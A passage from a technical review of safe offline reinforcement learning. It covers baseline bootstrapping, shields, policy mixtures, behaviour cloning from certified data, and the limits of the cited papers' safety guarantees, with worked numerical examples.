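Each record is now weighted by one ratio instead of a product of many. For the combination 2A − B in the two-state queue, the largest ratio to A's occupancy measure is 0.34/0.24, or about 1.4, however long the runs are. Whole-run weighting would give a logged run of 20 slow steps with a short queue a weight of about 770.

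The ratios are unknown because the new policy has never run. But its occupancy measure must satisfy the balance equation, so the operator can look for ratios that make the weighted time in each state match the weighted arrivals in the logs. With few states, this means solving linear equations. With many states, the operator has to approximate the ratios with a simpler function, such as a neural network, and the estimate may be wrong if no function of that type fits them.

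Weighting pairs can evaluate runs that never occurred in full, which weighting whole runs can't do. Suppose policy 1 enters a hall by the left door and leaves by the red exit, while policy 2 enters by the right door and leaves by the blue exit. No logged run goes from the left door to the blue exit, but the logs contain both halves of that route, so weighting pairs can still evaluate it.

But this works only if the state includes everything relevant. Suppose the only state recorded in the corridor's logs is the number of steps the robot has taken, and the new policy tosses a coin at each step. At every step, half the logged moves go left and half go right, just as under the new policy. All the ratios are therefore 1 and the estimated crash rate is zero, although the true rate is 50 per cent.

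Here, whole-run weights show that the logs are missing some of the new policy's runs. Half the pooled runs go left twice, compared with a quarter of the new policy's runs, so each of these runs has a weight of 1/2. The same is true of the other half, which go right twice, so the average weight is 1/2. It would be 1 if the logs covered all the new policy's runs, so half of those runs are missing.

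### Certified data and an unsafe policy

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, consider logs that contain both safe and unsafe runs but no measured safety costs. They filter the runs and train a policy to copy the actions in the ones they keep, a method called behavior cloning. The filter works as follows:

1. A judge compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one in each pair. A program learns from these choices to score every state.
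2. The program averages the scores over each run and ranks the runs.
3. The judge checks 200 randomly chosen runs and marks each as within or over the safety budget.
4. The program tests the top 15 per cent of runs. If few enough of the checked runs among them are over budget, it adds lower-ranked runs and tests again.
5. The program stops at the first failed test and certifies the last selection that passed.

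The main experiments allowed at most 25 per cent of the selected runs to be unsafe, with an error probability of 10 per cent. The top 15 per cent contains about 30 of the 200 checked runs and passes if at most four of them are over budget. If it fails, the program returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The program issued certificates on four of the 15 main tasks, which involved simulated robots. Checking more runs helps only if few enough of the highest-ranked runs are unsafe. On one navigation task, Haroon and Fleming calculate that checking 360 runs instead of 200 would raise the chance of a certificate from about two thirds to 90 per cent. If every possible selection contains too many unsafe runs, the chance of a certificate stays at or below 10 per cent however many runs the judge checks.

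The 10 per cent limit applies to the chance that the program issues a wrong certificate, not to the share of issued certificates that are wrong. On a task with a four-legged robot, the program issued a certificate in under 1 per cent of repeated trials, and all of them were wrong. A certificate is therefore weak evidence on a task where the program rarely issues one.

The cloned policies' average cost was within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, including some without a certificate. One failure was Swimmer, where a simulated robot has to limit its speed. Only 14.5 per cent of the selected runs were unsafe, below the 25 per cent limit, but the cloned policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. The paper calls this selection certified, but its results table does not list Swimmer among the four certified tasks.

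The average is imprecise, with a margin of error of 62, because the cost varied widely across five rounds of training. But copying only runs that were truly within budget also produced policies that exceeded it on three tasks, including Swimmer, where the average cost was 36.8. Even data containing only safe runs therefore do not guarantee a safe policy.

An exact copy should not do this because, as the second section showed, a policy that reproduces the average actions in each state also has the average cost of the runs, provided the state is complete. The excess must therefore come from imperfect copying or from information missing from the state. Small errors add up over a long run. A clone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each step has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in 1,000 steps, and that mistake may take it to a state where it has no example to copy.

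An exact clone of the logged behaviour can also match its average rate of safe actions while producing far fewer runs that are safe throughout. In an example based on Haroon and Fleming's, a fifth of the logged runs come from a policy that always acts safely, and the rest come from one that acts safely 70 per cent of the time. The state shows only the time step, not which policy is acting, so the clone acts safely 76 per cent of the time at every step. It completes 20 steps without a risky action in only 0.4 per cent of runs, compared with at least 20 per cent of the logged runs. Cloning only the runs that were safe throughout avoids this.

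Haroon and Fleming generated all the comparisons from the simulator's true costs, so human judges might do worse. They also measured the safety of the finished policies by running them, which is harmless only in a simulator.

### Rare hazards

Reweighting the logs gives an estimated rate of zero for any hazard that never occurred in them, so an upper bound is more useful. A policy that has completed 3,000 runs without a failure probably fails in at most 0.1 per cent of runs (see the section on vetting). If a new policy takes each action in each state at most *C* times as often, its failure rate is at most *C* times as high. With *C* = 10, the bound is 1 per cent. But the estimate of *C* is least reliable for rare state-action pairs, where an undiscovered hazard is most likely.

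Precautions can also look wasteful when the logs contain no accidents. Suppose one base policy brakes before a blind corner and another does not, and someone is standing behind the corner once in 1,000 passes. If the second policy passes the corner 300 times, there is a 74 per cent chance that its logs contain no accident. The logs then show that braking takes time but not that it prevents accidents, so an optimiser will remove it. The operator has to use other knowledge to include the danger in the safety cost, or use a shield that enforces braking.

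### Changes between and after the logs

When an operator combines logs from several policies, a change in the system can be mistaken for a difference between the policies. Suppose two policies each cost 10 in winter and 12 in summer, but one ran only in winter and the other only in summer. Giving the winter policy a weight of 2 and the summer policy a weight of −1 produces a predicted cost of 8, although the combination would still cost 10 in winter and 12 in summer. The operator can avoid this error by alternating the base policies over the same period.

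Rerunning some of the base policies can reveal whether the system has changed since the operator collected the logs. This check can miss changes in states that the base policies rarely visit. The operator also can't use it to predict changes that the new policy will cause. For example, if the new policy makes a queue move faster, more customers may join it, and the earlier logs won't contain this increase.

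## Offline methods that choose differently in different states

Logs may show that one base policy does well in some states and another does well elsewhere, but a mixture with one fixed set of weights can't take full advantage of this. On the three-vertex path a–b–c from the section on computation, for example, the agent would avoid the cost by always following policy a at the start and policy c at vertex a, but neither a step-level mixture nor a signed occupancy mixture can do this.

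Several offline methods decide state by state instead. They also need no exploration, but they return new policies, and the meaning of "safe" varies by method.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a single policy already in use, the baseline, and the logs it produced. Their method changes the baseline only where the logs contain enough evidence:

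1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the logs.
2. Mark a pair as uncertain if its count is below a threshold *N*.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities and costs from the logs.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action the same probability as the baseline does. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the lowest estimated cost.
5. Recalculate the costs under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

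Suppose a queue's logs contain 1,000 visits to the state with five jobs waiting, and the threshold is 100. The estimated cost includes all later steps.

| Service rate | Times logged | Baseline | Estimated cost | Ignoring counts | Bootstrapping | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 0.02 | 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Second | 500 | 0.50 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 400 | 0.40 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
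| Highest | 80 | 0.08 | 9 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

An optimiser that ignores the counts always uses the lowest rate, based on 20 records whose good results may be due to chance. Bootstrapping keeps the probabilities of the two uncertain rates unchanged and moves the rest of the probability to the third rate. The estimated cost in this state falls from 5.78 to 5.28.

The relaxed version may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. Here it drops the highest rate because that rate looks bad, which lowers the estimated cost to 4.96. Laroche and colleagues have no safety guarantee for this version, although in their experiments it was even safer than the strict one. An early anonymous draft of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* also tried banning uncertain actions, which often proved unsafe, since the baseline may depend on a rare action.

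The strict version keeps the baseline's probabilities for uncertain actions. It may choose among well-recorded actions in a new way, so the resulting policy as a whole may also be new. An action the baseline never takes has a count of zero, so the new policy never takes it either.

### What the guarantee requires

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true expected reward is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

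$$\zeta = \frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{(estimated improvement)}.$$

Here *V* is the largest possible size of the total discounted reward, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first part allows for errors in the estimated model, and the second is the model's predicted improvement over the baseline.

An earlier bound by Petrik and colleagues depended on the least-visited state-action pair in the data, so one rare action could make it useless. Here, the operator chooses the threshold *N*. A high threshold gives a strong guarantee but leaves most of the baseline unchanged.

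The guarantee applies when the baseline produced all the logs. The logs then contain at least *N* examples of any action whose probability the method raises, each followed by whatever the baseline did next. The corridor from the second section shows how the method can fail otherwise. Suppose the left-going and right-going policies have each completed 1,000 runs, and the operator pools their logs but names the left-going policy as the baseline. Both first steps are well recorded, so the new policy may step right. The logs contain no left move from there, so the method copies the baseline's probability of moving left, which is 1. The robot turns round and crashes, an outcome missing from the estimated model.

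An operator with several base policies can avoid this by estimating the baseline from the pooled logs. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) developed such estimates in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* for logs of human decisions, where nobody can write down the policy. They prove a guarantee relative to the true baseline and report that estimating it works almost as well as knowing it.

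In the corridor, the estimated baseline goes either way at the start and then always keeps its direction, so the new policy doesn't crash. Apart from discounting, this estimate is the state-by-state average from the second section, whose cost is the average of the base policies' costs. "No worse than the baseline" would then mean no worse than that average cost, and the new policy might have a higher cost than the best base policy.

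### An error budget instead of a threshold

With a hard threshold, an action with 99 records can't gain any probability, while one with 100 records can take over completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with an error budget ε for each state:

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a|x)-\pi_b(a|x)\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

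Here $\pi_b$ is the baseline, and the error *e* shrinks with the square root of the count. If the error in the queue example is 1/√count and the budget is 0.02, the method could move 21 percentage points of probability from the second rate to the third, or 7 points from the second to the rarely tried lowest rate.

Nadjahi and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first requires the new policy's choice in every state to be at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the estimated value of taking each action once and then following the baseline. Their algorithms meet this requirement only if they stop after one round of improvement. The second drops the requirement but assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow much from one step to the next. On average, the error of the next state-action pair must be less than 1/γ times the error of the current one.

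*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption fails in very simple systems. Suppose an action leads to one of two final states with equal probability. Each final state has about half as many records as the action, so its error is about √2, or 1.41, times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. In the paper's tests on random MDPs with discount factors above 0.6, the assumption never held for every pair.

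The counterexample invalidates the proof of safety but doesn't show that the method performs badly. In 10,000 trials on each of two test problems, the soft methods did better than strict bootstrapping, including in the worst 1 per cent of trials. However, Scholl and colleagues chose each method's settings by measuring how well they performed, which an operator who has only logs can't do.

They also repaired the method by adding the missing requirement from the first guarantee. The repaired version estimates each action's value by averaging the total rewards that followed it in the logs. With high probability, its loss relative to the baseline is at most ε*G*/(1 − γ), where *G* is an upper bound on the size of a run's total reward. The proof also requires these totals to be independent, but totals from overlapping parts of the same run are not.

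### How much data the bounds need

Scholl and colleagues tested the guarantees on Wet Chicken, a simulation in which a boat moves on a five-by-five grid of river above a waterfall. The boat earns more the closer it gets to the edge, and if it goes over, it starts again upstream. The baseline scores 29.5, a random policy 20.7 and the best policy 43.1.

They set the permitted loss at 8, which is already generous because it allows a score of 21.5, barely better than random. They calculate that strict bootstrapping would need about 1.83 million visits to each state-action pair before it could change the policy there. That figure corresponds to an error probability of 95 per cent. At the stated 5 per cent, the formula gives about 2.07 million. They left strict bootstrapping out of this test because it would almost always have returned the baseline.

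Their performance tests on the same river used a threshold of seven visits. By the same formula, the permitted loss would be about 4,300, although no run can earn more than 80. The theorem therefore can't explain why the method did well at that threshold.

The next table shows the average score in the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 trials. DUIPI is an older method that lowers an action's estimated value according to how uncertain the estimate is.

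| Logged steps | Repaired soft method | Same, using the variance of rewards | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The guaranteed score of both soft versions was 21.5 throughout. With 100,000 steps of data, none of the methods improved much on the baseline, even though the river has only 25 states. DUIPI did best with a million steps, but its guarantee assumes that errors are normally distributed and ignores correlations between them.

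### No worse than the baseline, or free of hazards

In all these guarantees, "safe" means that the new policy's expected reward is not much lower than the baseline's, not that the policy avoids hazards. Suppose a delivery robot's baseline policy earns a reward of 100 per run, minus 1,000 if the robot crashes. If it crashes in 0.1 per cent of runs, its average reward is 99. A new policy that earns 105 per run but crashes in 0.4 per cent of runs averages 101, so it counts as a safe improvement even though it crashes four times as often.

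In the Wet Chicken experiment, the only penalty for going over the waterfall is the lost position. A policy could send the boat over more often than the baseline does and still count as safe if it earned enough reward between falls.

A policy can also be free of hazards but much worse than the baseline. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station has no crashes but makes no deliveries.

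### Adding a shield computed from logs

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two kinds of safety. They point out that bootstrapping needs a safe baseline, because the new policy falls back on the baseline where data are scarce. Their method adds a shield that removes dangerous actions from both the baseline and the new policy.

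The operator must specify the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The program estimates the transition probabilities from the logs and puts an interval around each one. If it allows a 10 per cent chance that at least one interval misses the true probability, the intervals can be wide. On an eight-by-eight grid with four actions and three possible outcomes for each, the intervals for a state-action pair visited 100 times extend 0.22 either side of the estimates.

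For each action, the program then calculates the chance of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state. It assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible actions afterwards. If the chance of failure is above a limit θ, the shield removes the action. The baseline probability of the removed actions is split equally among the remaining ones. Bootstrapping then runs as before, except that it also keeps the removed actions fixed at probability zero.

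With high probability, the shield allows only actions after which the agent could still keep its risk within θ. This guarantee limits the risk of single actions but not of a whole run, because the agent doesn't have to take the safest actions afterwards and the shield ignores risks the agent has already taken. Suppose a robot meets ten puddles, and driving through each one ruins it with probability 0.1, while going round is harmless. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the robot to drive through each puddle, because it could go round all the later ones. A robot that tries to drive through all ten has a 65 per cent chance of being ruined.

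Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded versions of bootstrapping and DUIPI on four problems, with 1,000 trials each. The problems were random MDPs with traps, Wet Chicken with a penalty for going over the edge, an icy grid with holes, and a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. With small datasets, the shielded versions had higher average rewards and generally did better in the worst 1 per cent of trials. With large datasets, the two versions mostly performed alike. In Pac-Man, the average for the worst 1 per cent of shielded trials was higher than the average for all unshielded trials, regardless of the amount of data.

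On the icy grid with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but also failed to reach the goal. On the random MDPs, the average reward with little data was slightly negative, which means that some policies still ended up in traps. Galesloot and colleagues judged safety mainly by whether the average reward was negative. A negative average shows that the agent sometimes entered an unsafe state, but this can also happen when the average is positive.

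The shielded versions also had an advantage over the others because they knew which transitions were possible. The results with little data don't confirm the guarantee, which holds only if at least one action in every state passes the safety test. If none passes, the program allows the action that comes closest and any others nearly as good. Wide intervals make it more likely that no action passes, so the guarantee may not apply in the cases where the shield helps most.

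### Imitating the best of several baselines

*Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* (Marinov, Agarwal and Trofin, 2024) uses several baseline policies, each of which may be good in different situations, whereas bootstrapping improves a single baseline. Its algorithm, BC-Max, runs every baseline from each of many starting situations, called contexts. It keeps the run with the highest total reward for each context, then trains one new policy to copy the actions in those runs.

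Suppose two kinds of context are equally common. Policy 1 earns 10 on the first kind and 2 on the second, and policy 2 does the reverse. Either policy alone averages 6, and so does any episode-level mixture of them. Choosing the better policy for each context would earn 10, which BC-Max is designed to match.

The shortfall of the learned policy, averaged over contexts, is at most of the order of

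$$\epsilon H + \frac{H^2 \ln(H|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where *H* is the number of steps in a run, *n* the number of contexts and |Π| the number of policies the program can choose from. The remaining quantity, ε, is the share of contexts in which even the most suitable of these policies fails to reproduce the best run. The square of *H* appears because longer runs have more steps at which the copy can go wrong, and one error can spoil all the steps after it. With runs of 100 steps, a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, reducing the second part to 1 takes about 214,000 contexts, ignoring constants. Marinov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can need much less data in general.

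They also show why the standard can't be higher when the logs contain only total rewards. Suppose one policy always takes action 1 and the other always takes action 2, and each earns 0.5 over two steps. Taking action 1 and then action 2 might earn 1 or nothing. The logs would be the same either way, so no algorithm could determine from them whether to switch.

The experiments concerned inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Each decision affects the size of the finished program, which should be as small as possible. A context is one module of the program. Marinov and colleagues started each of their two experiments with a single policy that an earlier project had trained by reinforcement learning. After each round of copying the baselines, they added the learned policy to the set and compiled the modules again, so the method itself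 produced most of the "several baselines".

The first experiment used about 30,000 modules of a search application for training. The learned policies produced smaller programs than the starting policy, both on that application and on a different one. Adding exploration, which does no harm in a compiler, reduced program size further. It consisted of trying the reverse of the least certain decisions and keeping the smallest result.

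The second experiment used Chrome for Android, which took up 213 megabytes under the starting policy. The learned policies reduced this, but the training and test programs were the same, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on new software. Picking the best available policy separately for each module saved more space than the learned policy did, although the gap narrowed over the rounds.

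The BC-Max paper does not claim that the method is safe in either sense. Its bound is an average over contexts, so the learned policy may do worse than every base policy in some of them. If rewards leave out a hazard, the highest-reward run may be the one that skipped a precaution. The base policies and their recorded runs stay fixed within a round, but the learned policy can switch from imitating one base policy to imitating another mid-run, and nobody has vetted that combination.

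The theory also assumes that the same sequence of actions always has the same outcome in a given context. A compiler can process the same module under every policy to compare the results, but a clinic can't treat the same patient under two protocols. If outcomes depend on luck, the best run may just be the luckiest. For example, if two policies each succeed independently at random in half their runs, at least one of them succeeds 75 per cent of the time, but a copy of either policy still succeeds only half the time.

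### Choosing the best policy in each state

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) introduces a method called MAMBA. According to Marinov and colleagues, MAMBA competes with the best base policy in every state, not only in every starting context.

On the path a–b–c, there is only one starting state and every base policy incurs the cost, so BC-Max can only copy a run that incurs it. A controller that chooses a policy again in every state can avoid the cost by following policy a to vertex a and then switching to policy c, which is better from there.

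If the controller knows each base policy's expected future cost in every state, switching in this way never does worse than the best base policy. The controller changes policy only when the new one has a lower expected cost from that point on. This guarantee covers only the cost that the controller compares, so a hazard that the cost leaves out can still become more frequent.

Logs may not contain the information needed for this comparison. For instance, the right-going policy's logs contain nothing about the left side of the corridor. MAMBA deals with this by learning in the live system, where it runs the base policies or the policy it is learning. On a real machine, some of those runs would test unvetted policies.

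### Learning a mixture from data

Some offline methods return a mixture of policies that they have learned themselves. Le, Voloshin and Yue proposed an early one in 2019 for problems with a safety budget. It alternates between training a policy on the logs and adjusting a penalty for safety costs. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise it because it has to estimate each new policy's performance from the logs before adjusting the penalty. These estimates take a lot of computation, and their errors can build up.

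Their own method, O3SRL, also alternates between the two tasks. In each round, it replaces the logged reward *r* with

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\big(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa\big),$$

where *c* is the logged safety cost, κ is the budget for the total discounted cost, and λ is the penalty. An ordinary offline learning algorithm then trains a policy on the new rewards. A second algorithm adjusts λ, which should rise when the policy exceeds the budget and fall when it stays within it. In theory, the method returns an episode-level mixture of the policies from all the rounds. Chemingui and colleagues prove that this mixture comes close to the best trade-off between reward and safety cost, provided that the offline learning algorithm is accurate enough.

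"Safe" here means that the expected safety cost stays within the budget, so the term concerns hazards, but only on average. As with other episode-level mixtures, some runs may follow a policy that exceeds the budget.

Banijamali and colleagues combine policies that engineers have already vetted individually. But in O3SRL, only the logs and the budget are fixed. Every policy in the mixture may be new, and may never have run anywhere before the mixture first draws it.

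The version that Chemingui and colleagues tested returns only the last policy instead of a mixture, because storing a policy from every round would take too much memory. It also chooses λ from only five values and trains each policy briefly before changing λ. The proof for the mixture doesn't cover this version.

They tested it on eight tasks in which simulated robots had to move quickly or circle within limits, and compared it with eight other methods. It was the only one whose average cost stayed within a strict budget on every task. Among the methods that stayed within the budget, it had the highest reward on two tasks and came second or third on the others.

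Each average covers only three trained policies. On the task with a running drone, the average cost was 0.68 of the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, two of the policies must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the budget. An operator who trained only one policy could have ended up with the one that exceeded the budget.

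## What is gained by adjusting the mixture in live operation

An offline method has to choose its policy before anyone has run it. In the eight-queue study, the policy chosen this way achieved less than half of the improvement that a live search found. Three newer methods allow some live trials, under very different safeguards, and help show what is lost by banning exploration completely.

### Tuning the weights on the running system

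Zaki, Mohan and colleagues (2022), in *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning*, start with several given controllers and a system with unknown transition probabilities. They look for the best step-level mixture of them by running mixtures and measuring the rewards. They call this improper reinforcement learning because the result doesn't have to be one of the given controllers. They don't assume the controllers are safe.

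Each of the *M* controllers has a score $\theta_m$, and at every step the system draws controller *m* with probability

$$w_m = \frac{e^{\theta_m}}{\sum_{j} e^{\theta_j}}.$$

All the scores start equal. Each update moves them in the direction that raises the mixture's expected reward *V* fastest:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta V.$$

This is policy gradient applied to the weights, and η is the step size. The gradient is unknown, so the experiments estimate it as follows:

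1. Pick a random direction and shift the scores a distance α in that direction.
2. Run the mixture with the shifted scores ten times and average the total reward.
3. Multiply the direction by this average and by *M*/α.
4. Repeat for ten directions and average the results.

One update therefore takes 100 live runs of mixtures that nobody has vetted. With two controllers and the paper's α of about 0.32, the first trials give each controller between 39 and 61 per cent of the weight.

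### How two unstable controllers can form a stable mixture

In the main queueing example, one server handles two queues and can complete one job per time step. A new job arrives at each queue with probability 0.49. Controller 1 always serves queue 1 and controller 2 always serves queue 2, so under either one the neglected queue grows without limit, by about one job every two steps. An equal step-level mixture serves each queue half the time, which is slightly more often than jobs arrive, so both queues stay finite. In simulations, the learned weights converged to this mixture.

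Switching between two safe policies was fatal in the corridor, but here failing to switch causes the trouble, because the server has to divide its time.

A signed occupancy mixture can't reproduce the stable result. If both queues start empty, states with a short queue 1 and a long queue 2 appear only in controller 1's logs. If controller 1 has a positive weight, the offline policy copies it in those states and keeps serving queue 1. The weights add up to 1, so at least one controller has a positive weight, and the queue it neglects can still grow without limit. In this example, an operator who bans live trials of mixtures gives up a stable system.

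The stable mixture is still far from the best policy. By standard queueing formulas, it averages about 50 waiting jobs, because the server often visits an empty queue while jobs wait in the other. Always serving the longer queue would leave about 13. When Zaki and colleagues added that rule as a third controller, the learned weights shifted to that rule.

The search can also pass through unstable mixtures before it reaches a stable one. If jobs arrive at the two queues with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, only mixtures that serve queue 1 between 60 and 70 per cent of the time are stable. The search starts at 50 per cent, so queue 1 grows by about one job every ten steps until the weights have moved far enough. A long queue can shrink again, but other systems may not recover. However, live learning can follow changes that old logs can't contain. In one simulation the arrival rates changed twice,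 and the weights adapted each time.

### The cartpole

The second test was the cartpole, in which a controller pushes a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. Zaki and colleagues calculated the best linear controller and made two faulty ones, one by adding a random error to its settings and the other by subtracting the same error. The search weighted the faulty controllers at about 0.53 and 0.47. Under the first faulty controller alone, the pole fell within 500 steps in 38 of 100 trials. It stayed upright in most trials under the mixture and in all trials under the best controller.

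This test favours mixing because the two controllers' errors are exact opposites. An equal mixture therefore pushes the cart, on average, just as the best controller would. Two controllers from different engineering teams are unlikely to have errors that cancel so neatly.

An earlier version of the work, Zaki, Mohan and colleagues (2021), in *Improper Reinforcement Learning with Gradient-based Policy Optimization*, gives a condition for stability. Suppose controller *i* can multiply the size of the system's deviation from its target by at most $a_i$ in one step. The mixture is stable if

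$$\sum_i w_i \log a_i < 0.$$

For example, one controller that cuts every deviation to 0.4 of its size can compensate for two that enlarge it by a factor of 1.3, since 0.4 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 0.68. But the condition can hold only if at least one $a_i$ is below 1, and that controller would be stable by itself. The condition therefore explains how a mixture can be stable when most of its controllers are unstable, but not when all of them are.

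The second case requires controllers with different weaknesses. Suppose a system has two kinds of deviation, and at each step controller 1 multiplies the first by 0.2 and the second by 1.5, while controller 2 does the reverse. Either controller is unstable alone. An equal mixture uses each about half the time, so two steps typically multiply each deviation by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and both deviations shrink toward zero in almost every run.

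Stability in the paper's sense is still a weak form of safety. The mixture in the same example is stable, but its average squared deviation grows by 14.5 per cent per step because a few runs happen to draw the same controller many times in a row. An operator who can't tolerate rare large deviations shouldn't accept this mixture.

### What the convergence results guarantee

For finite MDPs and exact gradients, Zaki and colleagues state that the gap between the best mixture's reward and the current one's after *t* updates is

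$$V^* - V_t = O\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{M\gamma^2}{c_t^2(1-\gamma)^3}\right).$$

Here $c_t$ is the lowest probability the search has so far given any controller in the best mixture. Based on their simulations, they conjecture that $c_t$ stays above some positive number. If so, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*.

This result would be surprising because finding the best step-level mixture is NP-hard, and the corridor is a counterexample. The robot's crash probability, 2*w*(1 − *w*), has zero slope at *w* = 0.5, where the search starts, so both weights stay at 0.5 even though either policy alone would always succeed. As a result, $c_t$ also stays at 0.5, and the formula wrongly implies that the gap disappears.

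Errors in an estimated gradient would soon push the weights off this balance point, but a search can also settle on the wrong policy. Suppose the left exit is three steps away and worth 1, while the right exit is two steps away and worth 0.9. From equal weights, shifting weight towards the right-going policy raises the reward, because two identical draws in a row are more likely than three. A search with exact gradients therefore ends with a reward of 0.9 instead of 1.

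The paper's second algorithm is an actor-critic method. A "critic" estimates the future reward from each state, and an "actor" uses these estimates to adjust the weights, which makes the updates less noisy. The basic version is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. A more elaborate version, natural actor-critic, comes within ε of the best mixture, plus two error terms, using a number of samples that grows as

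$$\frac{M}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^3}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving ε takes roughly eight times as many samples. One of the error terms is large when a controller is good in some states and bad in others. In the corridor, going left is correct on one side and fatal on the other, so the guarantee allows a large shortfall there. Zaki and colleagues say the algorithm needs no forced resets, but its printed sampling rule returns the system to a starting state with probability 1 − γ at each step, which a crashed robot can't do.

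### Trials that use up a safety margin

Ni and Kamgarpour use the episode-level scheme from the second section to avoid unsafe intermediate mixtures. The scheme gradually shifts weight from a safe policy to a more rewarding candidate.

Suppose the safe policy stays 0.2 below its budget, and the candidate might exceed the budget by as much as 0.8. If the candidate has weight α, the mixture is within budget when 0.2(1 − α) ≥ 0.8α, so

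$$\alpha \le \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.2.$$

The same rule gave the limit of 1/15 on free exploration in the first section's queue.

The first trials can justify a higher weight on the candidate. Suppose the other policy is 0.2 below the budget, and runs at α = 0.2 show that the mixture is still at least 0.1 below it. Then the candidate can't exceed the budget by more than 0.3, because 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1, and the limit on α rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

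The paper's schedule is more cautious. Before the first increase, its test confirms only that the safe policy has about half the margin predicted in simulation, so the candidate's first weight here would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11 per cent. Ignoring small error terms, each later increase cuts the ratio of safe weight to candidate weight by a third, from 8:1 to 5.3:1 and then 3.6:1. After 17 of these increases, the safe policy's weight is below 1 per cent.

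The algorithm tries the candidate with the highest predicted reward first. If the average reward or safety cost differs from the prediction by more than the allowed error, the algorithm discards that candidate and returns to the safe policy before testing the next.

These tests take many runs. With γ = 0.9, a margin of 1 on a scale with a maximum of 10, one million planned runs and a 5 per cent error probability, the formula requires about 58,000 runs before the first increase. The number of runs required is inversely proportional to the square of the mixture's predicted margin. If the candidate only just meets the budget, a mixture with 80 per cent of its weight on the candidate has a fifth of the original margin, and testing it takes 25 times as many runs.

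The total number of real-world samples grows as

$$\frac{C}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ξ is the safety margin, ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, and *C* is the number of simulated tasks needed so that nearly every real task closely resembles one of them. The best earlier method that learns safely without simulated training has the square of the number of states times the number of actions in place of *C*, and a sixth power of 1/(1 − γ). Simulation therefore saves a lot of live data if real tasks are similar to each other. If they vary evenly along many dimensions, *C* becomes so large that the advantage disappears.

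Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that, for some families of tasks, no algorithm can guarantee a safe and nearly optimal final policy with substantially fewer samples, even if it may violate the constraint while it learns. In these hard cases, satisfying the constraint throughout learning increases the number of samples needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

The test environment was a seven-by-seven grid where the agent had to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. The tasks differed only in how often a move went in a random direction. The best policy took a short route between the unsafe cells when there was little randomness, and went round the edge when there was more. In ten test tasks, the new method and three comparison methods all stayed within the safety budget. The new method lost about half as much reward during learning as the best of the others.

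A safe starting policy was easy to find in this test, because any policy that is safe with the most randomness is also safe with less. The theory assumes that one policy meets the constraint with a margin in every task. That assumption fails if, for example, a valve must usually be open in one plant and usually closed in another that looks the same to the controller. The guarantee also requires the real task to come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

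### A few checked deployments

An operator may be able to test new policies occasionally but not adjust one continuously. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for services that recommend films or songs. New items have no logs, so a purely offline method has no direct evidence about them.

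The method trains a new policy on logged data and uses importance weighting to calculate a lower bound on its expected reward. In the experiments, this bound had to exceed 95 per cent of the existing policy's reward. The logs contain no recommendations of new items, so the calculation assigns each of these a reward of zero. This is a valid worst case when the reward can't be negative, as with clicks, but not for an untested drug, which could do harm.

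After each deployment, the method adds any reward above the threshold to a safety margin that later policies can use. If the existing policy earns 1, the threshold is 0.95, and the first new policy earns 1.05, the second has to earn only 2 × 0.95 − 1.05 = 0.85 to keep the average of the two new policies at 0.95. The second main experiment credited at most 1.05 per deployment, but after four deployments credited at that maximum, a fifth policy could still pass with a reward of 0.55. "Safe" refers to the running average, so a single deployed policy may be much worse than the one it replaced.

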